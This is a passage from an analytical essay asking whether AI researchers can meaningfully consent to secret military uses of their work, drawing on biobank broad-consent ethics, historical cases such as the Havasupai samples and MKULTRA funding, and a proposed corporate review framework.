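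Hansson also limits what broad consent permits. A biobank donor consents to biomedical research, but not to police forensics, tests of parenthood or use by immigration authorities. He says other rules must govern those uses. So even a leading defender of broad consent excludes the uses by which a state exercises power over individuals. A researcher hired to improve a chatbot could argue that her consent similarly doesn't cover military targeting. Her employer could answer that biobanks have a stated medical purpose, while a general-purpose model is meant to do whatever customers need. Whether her consent covers targeting would then depend on what the company told her the model was for.

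Supporters of broad consent also require safeguards after the donor has signed. Hansson, Dillner and colleagues (2006), in *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?*, set three conditions. The biobank must handle personal information safely, donors must be able to withdraw, and an ethics board must approve new studies and any change in the biobank's legal or ethical authority. Bioethicists convened by the US National Institutes of Health reached much the same position, according to The Ethics Blog (2015), and added that donors should keep receiving information as far as possible.

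### Letting someone else choose

Mark Sheehan, an ethicist at Oxford, defends broad consent but thinks its other supporters concede too much. Sheehan (2011), in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?*, notes that they usually appeal to the benefits of research and the low risk to donors, or question whether informed consent matters so much. In a letter to a medical journal the same year, *Broad consent is informed consent*, Sheehan (2011) imagines someone who is late for dinner and asks a friend to order for him, as long as it isn't seafood or sprouts. The latecomer has made a perfectly good decision about who will choose his meal, even though he doesn't know what he will eat.

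A person who delegates a choice needs different information from a person who makes it. Sheehan and colleagues say someone who delegates should want to know how the other person will choose, by what values, and with what aim. A biobank donor therefore needs to know what the biobank is for, who approves studies, and how they decide. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes this as consent to governance, in which the donor gives up control over particular projects and trusts a group of people instead. The article says the group should include some of the participants.

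This is the best argument that oversight can replace detailed information, and it suits classified work better than Hansson's. Secrecy law hides operations, but it doesn't have to hide how a company decides which contracts to accept. The argument also applies whether the missing details don't exist yet or someone is withholding them. The late diner has delegated the choice either way, even if his friend has already ordered and wants the meal to be a surprise.

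The dinner has safeguards that classified work lacks, though. The diner told his friend what he won't eat, and he sees the plate when it arrives. If he finds prawns on it, he can complain, and he will order for himself next time. An AI researcher who delegates her choice to her employer never sees how her work is used, so she can't judge whether her trust was sensible without reports from somebody who does.

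Some ethicists would give donors more control than Sheehan would. Under a system called dynamic consent, donors use a website to choose which kinds of study to join, and they can change their choices later. Sheehan and colleagues object that nobody has explained why donors should have the authority to design their own participation. An airline passenger can decide whether to fly but can't redirect the plane once it leaves the gate. A volunteer on an overseas aid programme usually can't demand another country halfway through, because the people she went to help depend on her. Customers in a sandwich shop can choose their own fillings because the choice affects only their own lunch. Sheehan and colleagues think research is more like the aid programme, so experts should set its terms and donors should decide only whether to accept them.

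An AI company could say the same to its staff. It sets the terms on which it sells models, and a researcher who dislikes them can decline the job, so thousands of contributors would not each hold a veto. But Sheehan and colleagues give authority to researchers because research serves the public and is governed by expert bodies, whose principles should include independence, openness and representation. A company's authority comes from owning the model. Ownership entitles the company to set terms, but it doesn't make those terms good enough to support informed consent.

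Broad consent still has critics in medicine. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* reports no consensus that broad consent is truly informed. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, describe a healthy 25-year-old who lets a biobank see all her future medical records. Years later those records may mention mental illness or domestic violence, and she might refuse if asked again. She has a right to withdraw, but she has probably forgotten that she agreed. Rothstein and his coauthors want US law to limit access to future records to a period such as five years, after which the biobank would have to ask again.

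Sheehan can answer part of this criticism, because he and his colleagues accept that a biobank may need fresh consent when its policies change. Google made such a change in 2025 when it dropped its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance work. A biobank that followed their advice would have considered asking its donors for consent again after a comparable change.

### The elements that US rules require

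The Common Rule, the US regulations that protect people who take part in research, has allowed broad consent since its last major revision, which institutions had to follow from January 2019. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that broad consent covers only later research on stored information and samples that can identify the donor, so researchers cannot use it to test a new drug on a patient. They may not omit or alter any of its required elements.

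Many of these requirements also apply to ordinary consent. Researchers must describe foreseeable risks and benefits in understandable language, and tell donors that participation is voluntary and that they can stop without penalty. Six apply only to broad consent, and most of those have a plausible counterpart at an AI company.

| What a donor must learn | A counterpart for an AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
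| The general types of research that may follow | The general types of government use, such as supply planning, intelligence analysis or target selection |
| Which information or samples researchers might use, whether they might share them, and with what kinds of institution | Which models the company supplies, and to what kinds of agency |
| How long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely | How long the contract runs, and whether later models will reuse her methods |
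| That nobody will tell her about particular studies, and that she might have refused some of them | That nobody will tell her about particular operations, and that she might have refused to help with some of them |
| That she may not receive medically relevant results | That she may never hear whether the model's output was right |
| Whom to ask about her rights, and whom to contact about harm | A named person outside the sales team |

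The fourth element is unusually frank because donors have to read that they might object to some of the research and that it could go ahead anyway. A donor who signs can't later complain that she wasn't warned. An offer letter that warned of secret uses could add the same admission, which would help researchers understand their position much better than the phrase "any lawful use" alone.

The rule's test for the first element is whether a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the research that scientists actually carry out. Wording that a lawyer could stretch to cover the research isn't enough. In 2023, a reasonable person who agreed to improve a company's chatbot would probably not have expected classified military work. By late 2026, after months of headlines about Pentagon contracts, a reasonable person might well expect it. The same job description can therefore support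 wider consent from someone who joins later.

The test doesn't require a complete list. Maloy and Bass say that naming every conceivable study is neither possible nor desirable, and that broad categories should be enough. They make an exception for research that could raise sensitive ethical, moral, religious or cultural issues, such as work with embryonic stem cells, because respect for the donor favours naming such research. An AI company that followed this advice could group inventory, translation and maintenance in one category, but would name target selection and surveillance specifically.

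If a donor refuses broad consent, the rules also bar an ethics committee from waiving the requirement and letting researchers use the sample anyway. But Rothstein and colleagues describe a large loophole. US researchers may remove the identifying details from samples and records, then use them without the donor's knowledge or consent and without outside oversight.

This exception makes sense only if a donor's main interest is privacy. A company might like it, since nobody can trace a model's output on a military network to the engineer who improved its instruction following. But the researcher is concerned about what her work helps other people do, and anonymity doesn't address that. Some donors have the same concern.

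### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from about 200 of them. Tribal members understood that the research was about diabetes. The consent form gave a wider purpose, to study "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research implied that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, which contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the canyon.

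Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe sued the next year. A trial court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, but the Arizona Court of Appeals revived it in 2008. In 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 tribal members and returning the remaining samples. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, maintained that the donors had agreed to wider genetic research, but the case settled before any court decided whether they had.

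Each side had evidence for its reading of the form. Schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder, so the form arguably covered it, even though the donors had been thinking about diabetes. Migration isn't a disorder, and a reasonable person probably wouldn't have expected the form to permit research on it. It was also the sort of culturally sensitive subject that Maloy and Bass would have named. A short list of intended studies would have exposed the disagreement in 1990, when the donors could still refuse.

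Some Google staff are in a similar position if managers did assure them that the company wouldn't accept "all lawful use". They relied on what people told them, while the written terms allowed much more. Their position is worse in one respect, because the Havasupai found out at a public presentation, and staff can't learn about classified operations that way.

### Turner's proposal for AI companies

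At an AI company, broad consent would need a list of excluded uses, a body that reviews uses, notice of changes and a way to withdraw. Alex Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to provide these. He wrote it in his own time while he was trying to stop Google's deal.

It has two exclusions. The first forbids using the company's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. That person must be identifiable and accountable, and must form an independent judgement about the target and the danger to bystanders. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them properly is forbidden even if a person is nominally in charge. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt. The second forbids using bulk data to profile people whom investigators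 haven't already identified individually for a specific reason. It covers data that agencies buy commercially and data about Americans that they collect incidentally, so it closes two of the gaps Senator Warren asked about.

A pacifist would get little from these exclusions, since they permit most military work, including logistics and much intelligence analysis. But she could learn that by reading them, which she could not do if the terms only said "any lawful use".

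A review body of seven employees would check contracts against the exclusions. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with governments. Two or three would hold top-secret clearances, read the classified details, and give their colleagues an unclassified summary of whether the system complies and why. The body would have to review contracts that might involve targeting or profiling before they were signed, normally within ten working days, and could review the rest after signing.

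The body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke the rules, the chief scientist or chief executive could still proceed after giving it a written explanation. An annual report to all AI staff would state how often the company's leaders had overruled the body. To change or abolish the body, the company would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. This protection is useful because a new chief executive or board might quietly revise a company's contract language, as Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* points out.

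An employee's right to stop working on a government deployment is narrower. She could ask whether the deployment complies, and would get one of six standard answers within ten working days. If the answer was that the company's leaders had overruled a finding, the company could no longer require her to work on that deployment. She would learn which of the two exclusions the deployment broke and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive had allowed it to proceed, but not the details of the finding or the reasons for overruling it.

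Sheehan could reasonably call consent under these rules informed, because staff would know who decides and how often those people ignore advice. Hansson and colleagues would probably want more, since their conditions include approval by an ethics board, and this body could only advise. Its seven members would also all be employees appointed by the chief scientist. Turner made the body advisory and gave the sales side two seats so that executives might accept it.

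A more serious gap arises with general-purpose models, because only people assigned to a particular deployment have the right to ask about compliance and leave. Someone who improves instruction following for every customer has no such assignment. She would receive the annual report and could report a suspected violation, but she would not have that right.

Nobody has tried the framework. By Turner's account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, it was not evaluated, and Google signed the deal. Even a company that adopted it might not follow it closely. In *Broad-scale informed consent*, Chandler, Brady and colleagues (2019) surveyed 61 US medical research centres. They asked those with consent policies in place or under way to rate, from 0 to 100, how well their practice matched the policy. For stored samples, the median rating was 76.5, but ratings ranged from 1 to 100.

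### Limits that the supplier cannot check

Biobanks can enforce limits more easily than AI companies can. A scientist who wants stored blood for a new study has to apply to the biobank, which can refuse. A government that already has a general-purpose model on an air-gapped network can start a new use by typing a new prompt, without applying to anyone. Broad consent depends on someone checking new uses against the limits, so the limits may seem worthless without that check.

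Limits on consent can matter even when outsiders can't check whether officials follow them. Ethics committees also read applications and mostly rely on scientists to do what they said they would. Government lawyers read contracts, and many officials will obey a clear prohibition even if nobody outside could catch them breaking it. The Pentagon fought hard to remove Anthropic's last two exclusions, although the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It would have had less reason to fight if the exclusions had made no difference to what officials felt free to do. But the department may also have objected on principle to a supplier setting conditions, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

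A written limit also settles what a researcher agreed to. If she agrees to work on a model that the contract bars from domestic surveillance, and an agency uses it for that anyway, the agency has gone beyond her consent. This holds even if she never finds out, just as a burglar who leaves no trace has still entered without permission.

A limit that no one checks gives a researcher no grounds for continued trust, because she would hear nothing whether the government kept its promises or broke them. She also may not know whether anyone could enforce the limit in a dispute. Lawfare notes that many of the AI deals reportedly use a flexible type of agreement outside the main federal contracting rules, so the safeguards and dispute procedures depend largely on what the two sides negotiated. Without knowing the type of agreement, outsiders can't assess whether a company's red lines are enforceable.

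Defenders of Google's contract could say that the government supplies the oversight, through its own lawyers, inspectors general and Congress. Hansson argues similarly that biobanks don't need special governance bodies because ordinary ethics boards already examine each new project. The argument would be strong if the ordinary system were working well, but *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, says the strategy treats testing and other core oversight as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. It adds that the "any lawful use" language moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. So the company gives up its checks while the department makes its own easier to skip. Congress is poorly placed to fill the gap. Warren complained in July that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts.

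Turner would make the limits depend on how closely the company can oversee each use. Any use that might involve targeting or profiling would have to run in the company's own cloud, or on a customer's equipment that stays connected to the company, where it can monitor the model and suspend service within 72 hours. On air-gapped networks, the company would supply only models built for one task, such as translation or predicting when machinery will need repair, and engineers would try to remove the models' other abilities. Each licence would expire after 12 months, and the customer would then have to return to the company for permission, as a scientist does at a biobank.

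The plan's technical weakness is that a determined customer might restore the missing abilities. Turner accepts this and aims only to make restoring them more trouble than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere. Little difficulty would be enough, since several competitors are willing to supply one, but the company's own researchers would at least not have helped. The commercial weakness is worse, because the framework would stop a company from putting a general-purpose model on an air-gapped network, a product Google already offers.

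OpenAI's published arrangement is closer to what this view requires than Google's reported one, because OpenAI's cleared staff could do much of what a review body would do. But a researcher without a clearance would still need regular reports on whether those staff were finding violations and what the company did about them, and the published terms don't guarantee such reports.

### The hypothetical researcher's case

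This view gives a different answer about the researcher than the first view does. When she joined in 2023, her employer described no range of government uses, named no exclusions and appointed nobody to review contracts, so there was no arrangement for her to consent to. Assigning her work to the company didn't create one. At most, she gave broad consent to the commercial business the company described when it hired her, and a reasonable person would not have expected that to include classified work.

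From the news in 2026, she learns a few things that the model should not do, but she still doesn't know who checks, what happens after a violation, or whether the company would tell her if it dropped an exclusion. If she just keeps working, she still hasn't given valid broad consent, even for her future work.

Her employer could change that without telling her any secrets. It could list the types of use, explicitly including targeting and surveillance, and keep those types off networks it can't monitor. It could also set up a review body with the power to refuse uses, publish the yearly counts, and promise to ask for her consent again if the limits change. She would also need a real alternative, such as a transfer to work that doesn't go into the government's models, which may be hard to find if her speciality improves every model. If she accepted those terms, this view would count her consent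 as informed, even though she would know no more about specific operations than she does now.

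## The view that nobody can consent to uses kept secret from them

A third view denies that consent to secret uses can be informed. Its defenders would welcome a list of uses and a review body, but they think neither is enough while other people know how the researcher's work is being used and the law stops her from finding out. This view is narrower than Árnason's complaint that broad consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. That complaint applies to any missing detail, whereas this view objects only to details that others know and the law keeps from the researcher.

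### Unforeseen and withheld uses

A biobank donor agrees to future studies that nobody has thought of yet, so the biobank can't be hiding them from her.

Once a biobank approves a study, its staff know about it and the donor doesn't, but she can usually find out. UK Biobank, for example, publishes summaries of the projects it approves, so a donor who worries about one kind of research can check the list and withdraw.

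An officer who uses a model on a classified network knows what he is asking it to do, and his commander may know too, but the use is kept secret from the researcher who improved the model. She has no list of uses to check, and an officer who told her could go to prison.

### Why withholding a fact can defeat consent

Suppose a couple buy a house beside an empty field, and a quarry opens there a year later. In one version, nobody had thought of a quarry at the time of the sale. In another, the seller hid a letter announcing it. Most people would say that the hidden letter undermines the couple's agreement to buy, while the unplanned quarry is bad luck. The couple suffer the same noise in both versions and knew the same amount when they bought the house, so how much they knew can't explain the difference.

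The philosopher Tom Dougherty gives part of the explanation in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He calls a fact a deal-breaker if it would make a person refuse to go ahead, and he argues that anyone who deceives her about one does not get her valid consent, even if other people would think the fact trivial. Taken alone, this idea might rule out too much. The couple would have refused to live next to a quarry in either version, so the idea might seem to invalidate agreements that both sides make in ignorance.

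Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum (2015) explain the difference better in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, a paper about medical trials. They argue that the main reason to disclose facts is to avoid illegitimately controlling someone's decision. The seller with the letter controls the couple's decision by choosing what they see. If nobody has planned a quarry yet, the seller can only guess what will happen to the field, as the couple can.

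Their account also gives the employer its best defence, because it condemns only illegitimate control. Governments have good reasons for keeping military operations secret, and an AI researcher has no general right to know about them. A defender of the view that nobody can consent to secret uses has to answer that the researcher is still uninformed, however good the reason for secrecy. A doctor may rightly refuse to tell a woman about her fiancé's illness, but if the illness would have stopped her from marrying him, she still hasn't agreed to marry a man who has it. This answer seems right about what she agreed to, though it gives her no complaint against the doctor.

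Courts don't always require one party to a deal to tell the other what it knows. In 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Hector Organ learned that the war with Britain was over and bought a large quantity of tobacco before most people had heard the news. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 per cent. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court said that he had no duty to volunteer the news. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that such a duty would be difficult to limit "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". A company could cite the case to defend keeping quiet, but Marshall's reason doesn't extend to classified facts, which an uncleared researcher cannot lawfully find out.

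Shared ignorance can sometimes undo an agreement too. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), Michigan's highest court let a breeder back out of selling a cow for about $80 because he and the buyer had both wrongly believed she was barren. She was pregnant, which made her worth about ten times as much. A biobank donor makes no such mistake if the biobank has told her that it will use her blood for studies nobody has planned yet.

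### When the employer doesn't know either

The researcher makes her agreement with her employer, who may know no more than she does about what happens on an air-gapped network. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the government isn't going to call Google to say that Gemini helped to bomb someone. He adds that Anthropic's chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. If the employer and the researcher are equally ignorant, the employer looks more like the biobank than the seller with the hidden letter.

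But a biobank reads a scientist's application before it hands over any blood, whereas the company has agreed to supply a model without learning what each use will be. The company is like a friend who asks to borrow a car for someone else, having promised that person not to ask what it is for. The driver is the one hiding the purpose, but the friend could have refused to act for him on those terms. A company that signs a contract without any right to see how the customer uses its model has likewise helped to keep its own staff ignorant.

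The company is also a poor judge on the researcher's behalf, because it doesn't know the uses either. Demis Hassabis has described Google's test for new work as whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner asks how Google can apply that test to lawful purposes it can't know about. Google could estimate in general terms whether arming a democracy does more good than harm, but it couldn't weigh a particular operation that an employee might object to. The problem is smaller at OpenAI if its cleared staff see as much as the company suggests.

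### The Google letter of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the defence department. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) describes hundreds of them as AI researchers. L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* reports that they came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and that more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, which gives an earlier count of 580, reports that two-thirds let the organisers publish their names and the rest stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total had reached about a thousand.

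Google workers who petitioned against classified Pentagon work named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among the uses they feared. If Google took the work, they wrote, "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* quotes their conclusion that Google could guarantee it had no part in such harms only by refusing all classified work. Google had reportedly proposed contract language against both uses, but staff thought nobody could enforce it technically because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

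The Google employees also asked the company to disclose its existing defence contracts in full and to set up a standing ethics board, including employees, to evaluate future military deals, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). With disclosure, staff would have known what customers may do with the models, and the board would have given some employees a say before a contract was signed. Neither would have let anyone see what officers did with a model afterwards, which helps to explain why the employees' main demand was that Google refuse classified Pentagon work.

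The Google workers' appeal to their CEO was mostly an argument about harm, and the published passages don't mention consent. CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work* quotes the signatories as saying that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, and they based their right to speak on this. But they also complained that such uses could happen without their knowledge. People who hold this view make the same complaint, which is about the secrecy more than defence work as such. One organiser asked Google to reject classified work "entirely for now", which leaves room for accepting it under better conditions.

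The 600 people who signed may not all hold this view. Turner thought that refusing every classified contract was the wrong line to draw, but he signed because he preferred it to no line. Others may have opposed all military work, secret or not. Staff at DeepMind's UK offices later asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. A right to refuse is of little use to someone who doesn't know what she is contributing to, so the staff would probably need disclosure as well.

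### The Microsoft letter on HoloLens

An earlier protest at Microsoft concerned a use that was unforeseen but not secret. HoloLens is a headset that displays computer images over the wearer's view. In November 2018, Microsoft won an army contract worth about $480 million to adapt it for soldiers, and the army said openly that it wanted to increase their lethality. In February 2019, Microsoft employees published a letter that said "We did not sign up to develop weapons" and asked the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, to cancel the contract.

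Part of their complaint was about work they had already finished. Many engineers had helped build HoloLens before the contract existed, expecting architects, surgeons and game players to use it. The company had since turned their work to a new purpose, and they couldn't take it back. Smith had said that employees with ethical objections could move to other projects. In their letter, the employees replied that this didn't help workers who weren't properly informed about how the company would use what they made. They also wanted an independent ethics board with power to enforce a published policy on acceptable uses.

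Nadella kept the contract, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. But the engineers could read the army's description of the headset and decide whether they were willing to work on it. Anyone who stayed on the project after that could give informed consent to the new purpose, even though nobody had foreseen it when the work began.

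The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan had a similar complaint about finished work, saying that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". A HoloLens engineer could say what the army was going to do with the headset, but this researcher may never know whether anything he improved has hurt anyone.

### Scholars who didn't know the CIA was paying

Government agencies have secretly used researchers' work before. In 1955, Harold Wolff, a neurologist at Cornell's medical school, helped set up the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, later renamed the Human Ecology Fund. It gave grants for research in psychology, sociology and anthropology until it closed in 1965. The money came from the CIA, as part of MKULTRA, a secret programme of research on interrogation and the control of behaviour. In August 1977, the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, told the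 US Senate that surviving records identified 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions involved in MKULTRA, including 44 colleges or universities.

The anthropologist David Price (2007) reconstructs the fund's work in *Buying a Piece of Anthropology*. Many of the scholars it paid didn't know who the real sponsor was. Their projects looked like ordinary social science, and the CIA took what it found useful. Price argues that research supported by the fund contributed to KUBARK, the CIA's 1963 interrogation manual.

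The fund supported a study of teenage gangs by the psychologists Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif, according to *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979) by John Marks, a former State Department officer. A source from the programme told Marks that persuading a delinquent to leave his gang was not so different from persuading a Soviet official to defect. The findings had many uses, as an improvement to an AI model's instruction following does, so a scholar might not have guessed from her own work who else wanted it.

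Another grant paid for interviews with Hungarian refugees. Jay Schulman, a left-wing sociologist who helped carry out the study, told Marks that social scientists have a personal duty to question where their money comes from and that he had been naive not to do so. That was honourable, but he was a little hard on himself, because the CIA had set up the fund so that anyone who asked would not learn where the money came from.

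These scholars consented to do a study and publish it. It is hard to believe that they also consented to help with interrogations, which the sponsor had worked to hide from them. AI researchers are better informed in one important respect, because the government announced its agreements with the eight companies. A defender of classified work can therefore say that the Human Ecology Fund case shows only that a company must reveal who its secret customers are, not what those customers do.

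### The Texas blood samples

Hospitals in the United States prick newborns' heels and send a few drops of blood to a state laboratory, which tests for rare diseases. In 2002, Texas began to keep the leftover blood spots indefinitely. It didn't ask the parents, and most didn't know the state had kept them. In March 2009, five parents sued the Texas Department of State Health Services in a federal case called *Beleno*, arguing that storing the blood for research without consent was an unlawful search and seizure and violated their privacy.

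The state settled in December 2009 and agreed to destroy more than five million samples it had collected without permission. The legislature had already passed a law that let parents have their child's sample destroyed, and in 2011 it required the state to get parents' consent before releasing samples for outside research.

Two months after the settlement, Emily Ramshaw (2010) revealed in *The Texas Tribune* that the state had given about 800 of the samples to the Armed Forces DNA Identification Laboratory between 2003 and 2007. The laboratory wanted them for a database of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, to help identify missing persons and investigate crimes. Officials had removed the babies' names, but this did not address any objection a parent might have to the purpose.

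The parents couldn't refuse because they, unlike the state, didn't know where the samples had gone. The laboratory's purpose may well have been good, and some parents would surely have agreed to it if asked. Another group of parents sued over the transfers, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2011 because they lacked standing, which requires plaintiffs to show an injury of their own. People who can't find out whether a secret use involved them will often struggle to show such an injury.

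The parents had never agreed to storage, so the case is weak evidence about someone who signs a contract. It is more useful for comparing kinds of secrecy. Texas had kept quiet about the transfers, but no law kept them permanently secret, and a reporter with access to state records could expose them. US freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified records, so a reporter who asked for a log of what Gemini did on a classified network would probably receive nothing.

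### Knowing that secret uses will occur

The strongest reply to this view is that AI researchers already know enough. They know that the military uses the models in secret, and they can imagine the worst of those uses. Quartz reports that managers told DeepMind staff at an internal meeting in January 2026 that more such deals were coming. Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped work the day after news of the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. She did so without being told what the Pentagon was doing with Gemini. If staff can make an informed decision to refuse based on the public facts, it seems strange to say that nobody can make an informed decision to accept based on them.

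This is a good reply, and agreed non-disclosure shows that a person can knowingly accept not being told. But refusing usually takes less information than accepting. A mother who receives a permission slip for a school trip to an undisclosed place can sensibly refuse because the school won't say where her son is going. If she signs, she has agreed to let him go somewhere the school chooses. It is much less clear whether she has agreed to a firing range, which she would have ruled out at once, and it is no clearer if the teacher had already booked the range when he handed her the slip.

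The reply works best for a researcher who would help with anything the law allows. Government secrecy hides nothing that would change her decision, so it would be wrong to tell her that she hasn't really consented. The claim that nobody can consent to a secret use therefore goes too far. The defensible version is that secrecy defeats consent to the uses a person would have refused had she known about them.

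### Accepting a risk and permitting a use

A researcher who carries on with her work does accept a risk that the government will use it in ways she objects to, but accepting that risk isn't the same as permitting those uses. Similarly, a shopkeeper knows that a few customers will steal from her over the year. She stays open because she has decided that the business is worth the losses, but she hasn't given anyone permission to steal.

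"Risk" may also be too mild a word for the researcher's situation. Suppose she would refuse to help with only one classified task in a thousand, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that at least one of the first 1,000 tasks is one she would refuse is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. After 10,000 tasks, it is above 99.99 per cent. A model with thousands of military users would quickly pass 10,000 tasks. So a researcher with even one fairly narrow objection should probably assume that her work will serve a purpose she would have refused, and that she will never learn when.

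The comparison with theft is limited because, unlike the shoplifter, the officer may not be breaking the law and has permission from the company that owns the model. The researcher can still say that her employer gave that permission without her consent.

People can be more or less informed about a risk they accept. When nobody has inspected a used car, both sides are gambling, since the buyer may pay too much and the seller may ask too little. If the seller has an inspection report and refuses to show it, the buyer can still go ahead, but she is dealing with someone who knows the car's condition. A researcher is in the same position as this second buyer. The government knows roughly how often it uses the model to select targets and how often to check inventory, and she has to guess. She can accept that there is some risk, but she can't make an informed judgement of its size.

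Defenders of the first view could answer that people often take poorly measured risks and that the law holds them to their choices. That is true, and a researcher who understood that secret uses were likely can't later claim to be surprised by them, but expecting those uses doesn't amount to authorising them.

### The researcher hired in 2023

When the hypothetical researcher took her job, neither she nor the company foresaw the classified work. On this view, their shared ignorance doesn't by itself invalidate her consent to work on a general-purpose model. But both had in mind a chatbot and commercial customers. Like the breeder and the buyer of the cow, they were wrong about something basic to the bargain, so it would be hard to argue that she agreed to military operations.

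Her position got worse in 2026, when the classified uses became withheld ones, even though she knew more than before. If she reads the news, thinks it over and stays, she accepts the risk of uses she would object to, but she doesn't consent to the uses themselves. Telling her manager that she is content with the contract would not change that unless she really has no objection to anything it allows.

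A researcher could still consent to some secret work. If her employer told her that the model would only translate documents, and she didn't mind whose, the contents could stay secret without affecting her decision. Target selection is different if her decision would depend on who the targets were and how carefully an officer checked the model's suggestions. If she were told only that the model would help select targets, she would lack the facts she needs, and her employer couldn't supply them.

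## The view that consent is the wrong test

The first three views disagree about how much a researcher must know before her consent counts. Defenders of a fourth view think her employer never needed her consent to sell the model she worked on, and that nothing she signed could justify a wrongful use of it. They ask instead whether her employer was honest with her and how much responsibility she bears for what its customers do with the model.

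### What consent waives

A surgeon who cuts a woman open after she has agreed to an operation doesn't wrong her, as a stranger making the same cut would, because she has set aside her claim to be left alone, though only for that surgeon and that operation. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, treat consent in general this way, as a means of waiving rights and obligations in controlled and specific ways. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes a "perimeter of rights" around each person, which she can relax for a particular purpose.

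People can waive only the rights they hold. A woman can't give someone permission to paint her neighbour's fence, because the fence isn't hers. Whether an AI researcher consented to a secret use of her work therefore matters only if the use would otherwise violate one of her rights.

A researcher does have a claim not to be deceived about her work. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that informed consent matters mainly because it assures people that nobody has deceived or coerced them. A manager who promises staff that there will be no military contract while he is negotiating one violates this claim. But the claim gives her no say over who the company's customers are. The company can respect it by telling her the truth, including that it will keep some things secret, and still sell the model to anyone it likes.

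A researcher may also have a claim of conscience, which some laws recognise by letting medical staff decline to take part in abortions. This claim protects her from being made to do what she thinks is seriously wrong. It would apply if her manager asked her to tune the model for selecting targets. It applies less clearly if he asks her to make the model follow long instructions and an officer later uses it to select targets. If her conscience forbids her to supply that officer at all, she has a reason to stop working on the model, but the company doesn't have to stop selling what she has already finished.

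Authors sometimes have a claim over how others use their work even after selling it. In 1948, Shostakovich, Prokofiev and two other Soviet composers objected to Twentieth Century-Fox's use of their music in an anti-communist spy film. They lost in New York, where the music was out of copyright, but a French court later ruled for their publisher. An AI researcher might feel much as they did, but the law gives her little help. Copyright doesn't cover methods, British law denies programmers the right to object to derogatory treatment of their programs, and US federal law gives such rights only to makers of certain visual art. Her moral case is also weaker than the composers', because a film's audience may suppose that the composer approves of it, whereas nobody who reads a model's output thinks of the engineer who improved its instruction following.

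The remaining possibility is that an AI researcher has no claim over how her work is used. A carpenter who sells a table can't choose who sits at it. If the buyers plan a burglary there, the carpenter may be horrified, but they haven't wronged him, and his permission wouldn't have made the burglary better. The researcher has even less control over what she makes, since under her employment contract the company owns it from the start.

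This seems right about the uses themselves. She has real claims to honesty and freedom of conscience, but they are against her employer, and an officer who types a prompt violates neither. Defenders of the first view might welcome this, since it leaves the company free to sell. But they also say that she has agreed to the uses, and O'Neill's account of consent undermines that. O'Neill argues that consent to one thing doesn't automatically extend to whatever follows from it. After a scandal at Alder Hey Hospital in England, some parents said that they had agreed to the removal of tissue, but not organs. Organs are made of tissue, yet O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic. Likewise, a researcher who agrees to improve instruction following hasn't agreed to everything the improvement makes possible, even if the company owns her work.

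### The people a secret use may harm

Suppose a researcher has every clearance she needs. She reads the plan for an air strike that her model helped to prepare, understands it completely, and signs a form approving it. Her consent meets every condition that the other views impose. But if the strike wrongly kills a family living near the target, her signature does not answer their complaint, because the claim not to be killed was theirs. If the strike was justified, it was justified before she signed. Either way, her consent makes no moral difference to the people the strike affects.

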